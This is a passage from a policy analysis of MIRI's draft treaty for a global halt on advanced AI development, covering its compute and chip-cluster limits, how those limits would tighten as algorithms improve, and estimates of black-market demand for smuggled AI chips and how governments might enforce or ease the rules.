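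Much of the rebound in drinking has no equivalent for chips. Households could ferment fruit juice or run a small still, and any town could support an illegal bar, but only a few factories in the world can make an H100. A rebound in smuggled chips would depend on chips diverted from those factories' lawful customers. It would also need buyers with millions of yuan to spend and a building with enough electricity, who are fewer and easier to find than drinkers. But American police at least tried to enforce Prohibition where people drank, and nobody enforces US chip controls inside China.

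## What computing would stay legal under a global halt?

The published proposals for a global halt would leave some AI computing legal. Under the most detailed one, anyone could own, without supervision, about $500,000 worth of AI chips at 2025 prices, and companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres. Laboratories that train large models would have no legal option, and buyers in countries outside the agreement could not normally import AI chips.

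If AI algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, governments would have to keep lowering the allowance for private owners, and after about four years it would cover only the slower home computers.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would begin as a pact between the United States and China that other countries could join. In a conference paper on the draft with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

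The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** no oversight.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴:** banned.

The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

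These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low limits on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

Governments would also have to put any chip cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents of computing power, or more than 1,280 GB of memory, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together over any network.

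The chip limit is meant to make illegal training very slow. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few individuals own that much computing power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100e to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

### How many chips a private owner could keep

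The first version of the draft counted only computing power. MIRI added the memory limit in 2026 because someone could have trained a large model on thousands of small clusters connected over the internet, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Under the new definition, an evader would need five times as many clusters and would pay nearly twice as much.

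The change makes a big difference for chips with a lot of memory and little computing power, like the H20. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under each version of the limit, calculated from their specifications.

| Chip | Computing limit only | With the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 4 | 4 |

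Under the first version, a company could have kept 13 eight-chip H20 servers without supervision, but now it could keep only one. That server would still be useful, because its 768 GB of memory can hold DeepSeek-V3, whose 671 billion weights take up about 671 GB at one byte each. A B200 server exceeds both limits, so its owner would have to move it to a monitored facility or remove a chip.

It is less clear whether small owners could buy replacements. One article of the draft requires governments to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility, which would leave private buyers with only second-hand chips. But in its notes, MIRI asks governments to watch sales above 1 H100e for signs that someone is building a large cluster, which implies that private sales would continue. Without new sales, the legal private stock would shrink as chips wore out, and MIRI estimates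 that they last only a few years.

### Running existing models in monitored data centres

Anyone with more than 16 H100e would have 120 days to declare the chips and move them to a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

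Inside these facilities, companies could still run existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty took effect. A business that rents chips to run a customer-service model would notice little change. Companies could lose this option in two ways.

If inspectors could not confirm that a facility's chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the most useful tools for checking a treaty are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Software that detects training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators weren't trying to fool it.

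MIRI would rely on inspectors and cameras at first, and possibly on slower cables between chips. A data centre with slow cables could run models but not train large ones. The treaty body could also restrict the chips' arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

A halt could lead chipmakers to sell chips weakened just enough to be legal. The H800's slowed links were still fast enough to train DeepSeek-V3, so a treaty would need a far lower limit on link speed than the U.S. export rule of October 2022 set.

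The second is that the models themselves could become too dangerous to run. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence, but that models able to automate much of AI development would need controls on inference as well as training. Governments that signed a treaty in 2027 would have to judge the risk again for much more capable models.

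### New chips and countries outside the agreement

Chip factories could keep operating under monitoring, and governments would close any they could not monitor. The United States and China could cap yearly production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. The draft also bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so buyers could not count on the next generation for more computing power within the limits.

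Sales of chips between member countries would normally be approved, and sales to anyone in a non-member country would normally be refused. Members would also need authorisation to sell other advanced chips to non-members, a category the draft defines broadly enough to include most modern processors. Companies in non-member countries could still rent chips in monitored data centres abroad, though MIRI suggests that members could ban this too.

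### Stricter and looser proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, suggest a lower limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with international monitoring starting above eight of the most advanced chips from 2024. How much computing that allows depends on the chip. Eight H200s come to 8 H100e, but eight B200s, which Nvidia began shipping in December 2024, come to 18, which is above MIRI's limit.

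Article II of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the limit at 16 H100e, counting only computing power. The figure of eight is therefore best read as an illustration of how low a limit might go. MIRI's draft also mentions 8 H100e as a possible later limit.

Other proposals restrict training more than ownership. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted with the campaigner Andrea Miotti, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation. The Global Compute Pause Button, which Ansari attributes to Ramiah and colleagues, would build the cap into the chips, so that each stops working after a fixed number of operations. Governments would control licences and keep a register of chips.

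Running a model uses operations too, so a simple operation counter would eventually stop a chatbot as well as a training run. A company that only runs models would depend on someone renewing its licence.

### What each buyer could lawfully get

The table compares three proposals with the rules in China from early 2024 to April 2025, when companies could buy the H20 freely. The entries for the Pause Button are inferences from its purpose and built-in caps.

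| Buyer | MIRI draft | Yudkowsky and Soares | Compute Pause Button | China under the H20 regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Up to 16 H100e or 1,280 GB, unmonitored | Up to eight top chips from 2024, unmonitored | Home computers; AI chips with a cap | Home computers; H20s in any number |
| Start-up running models | One or two servers of its own; more in a monitored facility | One server of its own; more under monitoring | Capped chips, if the licence is renewed | H20s or Chinese chips in any number |
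| Cloud customer | Existing models on any chip in a monitored facility | Monitored chips | Capped chips, if the licence is renewed | H20s at home; Nvidia's best chips rented abroad |
| Laboratory training large models | Nothing above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Nothing that would produce more powerful AI | Nothing above the cap | H20s in any number; Nvidia's best chips rented abroad |
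| State programme | Monitored facilities, with less access for foreign inspectors; no large training runs | Monitored chips; no more powerful AI | Nothing above the cap | Chinese chips; H20s unless on the US Entity List |

The US rules limited the quality of each chip Chinese companies could buy, but not the number. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the H20 as the upper bound of what they could legally buy. MIRI's draft would instead let a company own almost any existing chip, but would limit how many it kept unmonitored and what it trained on them.

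Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H20s would need about three and a half weeks to carry out as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3, and slower communication between so many chips would make it take longer. Such a run was lawful for a laboratory, but under the draft it would be illegal on any chip.

Companies that only run models could do better under a halt than Chinese companies did under the export rules. If China joined, the treaty body would apply a presumption of approval to sales of B300s to monitored data centres there, though the United States could presumably still refuse to export them under its own law. But the halt would also count Chinese-made chips towards the limit. The draft gives Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring. Chinese buyers who couldn't get Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026 faced no such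 limit on the domestic chips they bought instead.

Laboratories that want to train above the limit, secret state programmes, and most buyers of AI hardware in non-member countries would have no legal option. Some other buyers, such as a company that wants to run a large model without inspectors in the building, would have a legal option but might refuse it. Chinese companies that wanted to train large models could at least buy the H20, a poor substitute, but a halt would remove even that option.

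### What happens if the limits have to fall

Better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. According to the draft, governments would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate to keep the same control over what people could train. The table applies this rate to limits of 16 and 8 H100e, assuming the memory limit falls at the same rate.

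| Years after the start | Limit starting at 16 H100e | Limit starting at 8 H100e | What a private owner could keep under the first limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 16 H100s or 13 H20s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5 H100s or 4 H20s |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | One H100 or one H20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Home computers only |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | The slower home computers |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Almost nothing capable of AI work |

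After about eight months, a start-up with one server of eight H100s would lose the right to keep it privately. If the limit started at 8 H100e instead of 16, each such loss would come about eight months earlier, so the starting limit matters much less than the rate at which it falls.

Owners who exceeded the limit could still send their chips to a monitored facility and run models there. Developers would have no such alternative, because the training limit would also have to fall. If it fell at the same rate, training runs above about 10²³ operations would be banned after two years, and those above about 10²² after four. At first the ban would affect only developers of large models, but by the fourth year it would cover any run longer than about nine days on 16 H100s, including much university research.

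The limit might also drop suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would bring a limit of 16 H100e down to about 2. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately, for up to 30 days, before the United States and China had to approve the change.

MIRI does not want to lower the limits this far. It doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks they should not try, so the draft bans research into more efficient training. If the ban worked well and algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3, the limit would still be above 4 H100e after five years. But the ban would have to hold worldwide, including in fields where a few people with ordinary computers could make progress.

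Governments would also struggle to enforce very low limits. MIRI thinks clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and anything below 100 may be quite difficult. According to *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a LessWrong post about a paper on enforcement, a halt can probably be enforced only while dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100e, and owners who hide their chips may raise that figure. Setting the limit below that size would put more owners in violation of the law without giving governments a reliable way to find them.

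## How much demand for smuggled chips would a global ban create?

Governments would struggle to find small hidden clusters under a halt, but that matters only if enough people want to run them. No government has outlawed unsupervised AI computing, so nobody has measured that demand. Under the illustrative assumptions below, buyers would want about 50,000 to 700,000 H100e of computing power that they could not legally have. The top of that range is close to the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

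Most of the range in estimated demand comes from uncertainty about enforcement. Buying a smuggled chip in China breaks no Chinese law today, and a halt would change things for buyers only if Beijing punished them. The total number of smuggled chips is also a poor measure of the danger, because one hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would threaten the halt more than a thousand hidden clusters of 50.

### Why the black market could be larger

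In 2025, a Chinese company that lost access to the H20 could rent B200s in Malaysia, buy Huawei's chips, or use up its stock of H20s while it waited for Washington to lift the restriction. Under a halt, a laboratory that wanted to train a large model could do none of these things, and waiting would not help because MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades.

A global ban would also affect buyers who have never needed smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100e smuggled into China make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million. If the users of the other 97 per cent moved 1 per cent of their computing to illegal chips, they would want more than 210,000 H100e, about a third of the amount already smuggled.

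Buyers without a legal source have also paid a great deal. The late 2026 price of a smuggled server would cover almost six years' rent for the same chips in the United States, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) concludes that only a buyer with no other way to get computing power would accept it. A global ban would put many more buyers in that position.

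Demand for smuggled chips can last for years. One Shenzhen trader said that Russians and Iranians, whose countries are under US export controls, had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, according to The Insider. Tom's Hardware notes that these customers fly to China and pay the markup there. Demand for heroin after OxyContin's reformulation and for illegal alcohol under Prohibition grew over several years, so demand in the first months of a halt might be only a small part of the eventual total.

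Finally, a global ban would make cheating more rewarding. A company that buys smuggled chips today may gain a few months on its rivals, who are also improving their models. If all the rivals had stopped, the cheating company's lead would keep growing. MIRI accepts that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

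### Why it could be smaller

The grey market works as well as it does partly because buyers in China can use ordinary commercial law. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that anyone there may trade the chips as long as they pay the taxes. In September 2026, a dealer showed Caijing a contract for B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each, tax included, with a 5 per cent penalty for late delivery. A broker who lost 8 million yuan of a client's money to a dishonest intermediary in a memory-chip deal reported it to the Hong Kong police.

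If buying the chips were a crime, a cheated buyer could not enforce the contract in court. When prices rise, sellers already break contracts and pay the penalty. Without an enforceable contract, they could keep the whole payment, and the buyer's expected loss from fraud would rise.

The risk of losing the chips would probably deter fewer buyers than the risk of punishment. Suppose inspectors found one in five hidden servers each year and confiscated them at the end of the year. A buyer who expected three years of use would get about 2.4 on average, which raises the cost per year of use by less than a quarter. Chinese buyers already pay several times the US price, so few would stop buying because of that increase alone.

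At the same odds, the buyer has a 49 per cent chance of being caught within three years. If getting caught would destroy a business worth 500 million yuan, the expected loss is 244 million yuan, about 12 times the price of a 20 million yuan server. A large company would not take that risk for one server. A shell company set up just to hold the chips has no other business to lose, so deterring it would require punishing the people behind it.

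Keeping a cluster secret would also be hard, because it needs electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and people to run it. If 50 people knew about a cluster, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody reported it for three years would be 22 per cent. A family business with five trusted employees would be more likely to keep the secret, but it could not run many chips. In its summary of its 2026 papers, MIRI says whistleblower protection is easy to introduce because it needs no new technology.

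Many of today's buyers could not operate in secret. Data-centre operators who rent out computing power are among the smugglers' biggest customers, and they have to advertise to find tenants. If owning the chips were a crime, banks could no longer accept them as security for loans. Repairs would also become harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would ban the unauthorised resale of parts from discarded AI chips and have governments watch the repair trade, so a hidden cluster would shrink as its chips failed.

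A company that smuggles chips to keep up with its rivals would have less reason to do so if a ban stopped those rivals too. But a buyer that kept cheating could also gain more, because it could get ahead of everyone who had stopped. Which effect applies depends on whether the buyer can use an illegal model without revealing it. A company makes money from a model by selling access, and customers and inspectors would soon ask how it had trained something better than any legal model. An army or intelligence service could use the model in secret. A ban would therefore probably reduce illegal demand from companies and increase it from states.

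### Whether governments would punish buyers

The case for a smaller market depends on governments enforcing the ban at home. MIRI's draft requires each country to penalise people who carry out banned research, but its article on chip clusters sets no penalty for owners who hide one. Each government would have to write its own penalty into law and decide how strictly to enforce it.

Chinese enforcement matters most, because most known smuggled chips are in China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses cases from China's regulation of technology companies, finance and energy to argue that a treaty could fail there for domestic reasons, and that a viable one has to account for the country's politics and institutions. For example, a city that had invested in data centres might be slow to report the ones that broke the rules. But Beijing can restrict chips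 effectively when it wants to, as it did in 2026 when it stopped nearly all legal H200s at the border.

In countries that stayed outside the agreement, buying a chip would remain legal, as it is in China now. The evidence from Shenzhen is therefore a better guide to those countries than to members. MIRI argues that a halt could still work without them, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect violations. Even if such a coalition could limit what these countries build, their buyers would still want chips.

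### An illustrative estimate by type of buyer

An estimate has to start from the computing power that buyers use now and might lose. This includes Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e and the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. For the large developers outside China, the estimate assumes five companies the size of xAI, which Epoch AI estimates had about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Together, those five would have about 3.3 million. Adding a guess of 100,000 H100e for countries outside the agreement brings the total to about 5 million.

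The H20 ban of 2025 seems to offer a way to estimate how much of this total would become illegal demand. During the ban, smugglers' sales were worth 12.5 per cent of the revenue Nvidia lost and provided 45 per cent of the lost computing power. Applying these shares to 5 million H100e gives illegal demand of about 630,000 or 2.3 million H100e.

The two answers differ widely even though both percentages describe the same $1 billion of chips, and neither percentage can be applied to a halt. The first is a share of spending, so applying it to computing power is a mistake. Both include chips that smugglers would have sold without the ban. The ban also lasted only three months, left overseas rental open and made nothing illegal for buyers in China, while a halt would let most companies keep running existing models.

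The table therefore uses a separate low and high share for each type of buyer. **Every number in it is illustrative.** Epoch AI does not break down its total by type of buyer, so the split of the 660,000 across the first three rows is a guess. All the shares are guesses too.

| Buyer | Computing power now (H100e) | Low share | High share | Low illegal demand (H100e) | High illegal demand (H100e) |
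|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese operators renting out smuggled chips | 400,000 | 2% | 30% | 8,000 | 120,000 |
| Chinese companies and universities using their own smuggled chips | 200,000 | 5% | 50% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chinese state programmes using smuggled chips | 60,000 | 10% | 200% | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Chinese companies renting abroad | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Large developers outside China | 3,300,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 3,300 | 66,000 |
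| Buyers in countries outside the agreement | 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **5,060,000** | | | **47,300** | **706,000** |

The low shares apply if governments punish buyers and most companies accept monitored computing, and the high shares apply if enforcement is patchy. Operators get a lower share than companies with their own chips because operators have to find customers. The Chinese companies that rent abroad are mostly large internet firms that have usually avoided dealers for fear of breaking US rules, and they would have even more to fear from their own government.

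State programmes can exceed 100 per cent because a halt might make them want more computing power than they use now. The table leaves out states that already own plenty of lawful chips, such as the United States, because they could fail to declare some of those chips instead of buying smuggled ones. Some Chinese owners could do the same, so demand for newly smuggled chips would be smaller than the totals.

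Chinese buyers make up about three-quarters of both totals, partly because the estimate starts from Chinese smuggling, the only kind that anyone has measured. The result also depends heavily on the share of companies renting abroad that would buy illegally. If that share were half instead of a fifth, the high total would pass 1 million.

### Many small buyers and a few large ones

The danger to a halt depends on how much computing power one buyer can gather in one place. The next table uses MIRI's estimates of how long a cluster running at half of peak speed would take to reach the draft's training limit. The third column extends them to 10²⁵ operations, a level GPT-4 was the first model to pass. The last column shows MIRI's schedule for registering clusters of each size.

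| Cluster size | Time to 10²⁴ operations (the limit) | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 20 years | Year 2 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | 3.2 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 117 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 H100e | about a day | 12 days | Day 1 |

If the 100,000 H100e that Chinese companies and universities want in the high case were split evenly among 2,000 owners, each owner would need almost eight months to reach the limit and more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. If state programmes split their 120,000 H100e evenly among three sites, each site would reach the limit in seven hours and 10²⁵ operations in three days. The two groups want similar amounts of computing power, but the 2,000 owners could do much less with it, so the number of buyers and the total number of chips would both be misleading measures of the risk.

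Someone could still build a large cluster by buying many small lots. Dealers in 2024 sold 200 or 300 chips at a time, so a patient buyer could collect 10,000 H100s in about 40 orders. Some lots are much larger. A man whose company buys servers for Chinese firms told Caijing that B300s from what he called regular channels came in batches of at least 128 servers, or 1,024 chips. A batch of that size could reach the treaty's training limit in three to five days. At September's forward price it would cost about 1.3 billion yuan, which few buyers other than a state or a very large company could pay.

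Large orders are also easier to notice. Epoch AI records that a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was big enough that Nvidia inspected the site, although the chips still appear in Epoch's list of smuggling cases. Small buyers pose a different risk to dealers, since any of them might be an undercover officer. MIRI rates sting operations as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, but sees no role for them against clusters of 1,000 or more.

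Small owners could also pool their chips by training over the internet, though the draft's memory limit is meant to make this harder. If methods for this kind of training improved anyway, the total illegal stock would matter much more than it does in this comparison.

### What a treaty could keep legal

Governments could reduce illegal demand by letting buyers lawfully get some of what they want. This would mostly satisfy companies that run models. A state or laboratory that wanted to train a more powerful model would be satisfied only with permission to do so. But smugglers would have fewer ordinary customers, which would mean fewer dealers and repair shops for the dangerous buyers to rely on.

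Monitored access to existing models is the largest concession and is already in MIRI's draft. Some companies would refuse to have inspectors in the building, so the concession would work better with less intrusive monitoring. A paper by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, which MIRI summarises, finds that high-end AI chips behave differently when they train models than when they do other work. Readings from the chips could therefore show that a company was only running models, without revealing its data.

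The safety risk comes from letting the chips exist at all. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, MIRI thinks a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to create superintelligence, but with the chips in place it might need very little time. The draft agreement requires 12 months' notice from a country that wants to leave, but a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to give it. Monitoring would also get harder if the models became dangerous to run.

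**Inference-only hardware** would suit companies that refuse to have inspectors in their buildings. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, with ones that carry about 100 MB/s. A stricter version would limit the traffic to 100 KB/s and check it with devices that tap the cables. That would still allow about 25,000 fragments of text per second, at four bytes each, but it is far too slow for racks to train a large model together.

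The chips inside each rack would stay fast, though. The post puts a rack at around 100 H100e, and by MIRI's figures a cluster that size could reach the training limit on its own in 117 days. An owner could also put the fast cables back. Slow cables would therefore make monitoring cheaper, but governments would still have to visit the sites.

Allowing larger private clusters would remove more buyers from the black market. Many start-ups want very little computing power, and the draft's memory limit would already let an owner keep 13 of the 96 GB workstation cards that Thubron described as attractive to start-ups. Raising the limit from 16 to 100 H100e would let a company keep 12 servers with eight H100s each, enough for many businesses.

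It would also cut the time an owner needs to break the training limit from two years to 117 days. Linking small clusters into one of 1,000 H100e would take 10 of them instead of 63. MIRI considered a temporary version, in which governments register the largest clusters first and the smallest last. This would give small owners longer to comply, but it would also give states more chances to hide chips.

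MIRI suggests that governments could buy back chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for a hidden cluster. MIRI expects these incentives to work best for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, which are the hardest for governments to find.

The price would be hard to set. Buying all 660,000 smuggled H100e would cost about $15 billion at the mid-2025 price of a B200 server, and about $65 billion at the price dealers were asking for B300s in late November 2026. If governments announced the higher price in advance, smugglers would rush in more chips to sell to them. Governments could limit this by paying only for chips that owners could show they had before a cut-off date, but many owners of smuggled chips have no genuine paperwork.

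Governments would also have to destroy the chips they bought or put them under international monitoring. Otherwise a buy-back would transfer computing power from thousands of small owners to a state, the kind of owner that could do the most with it in secret.
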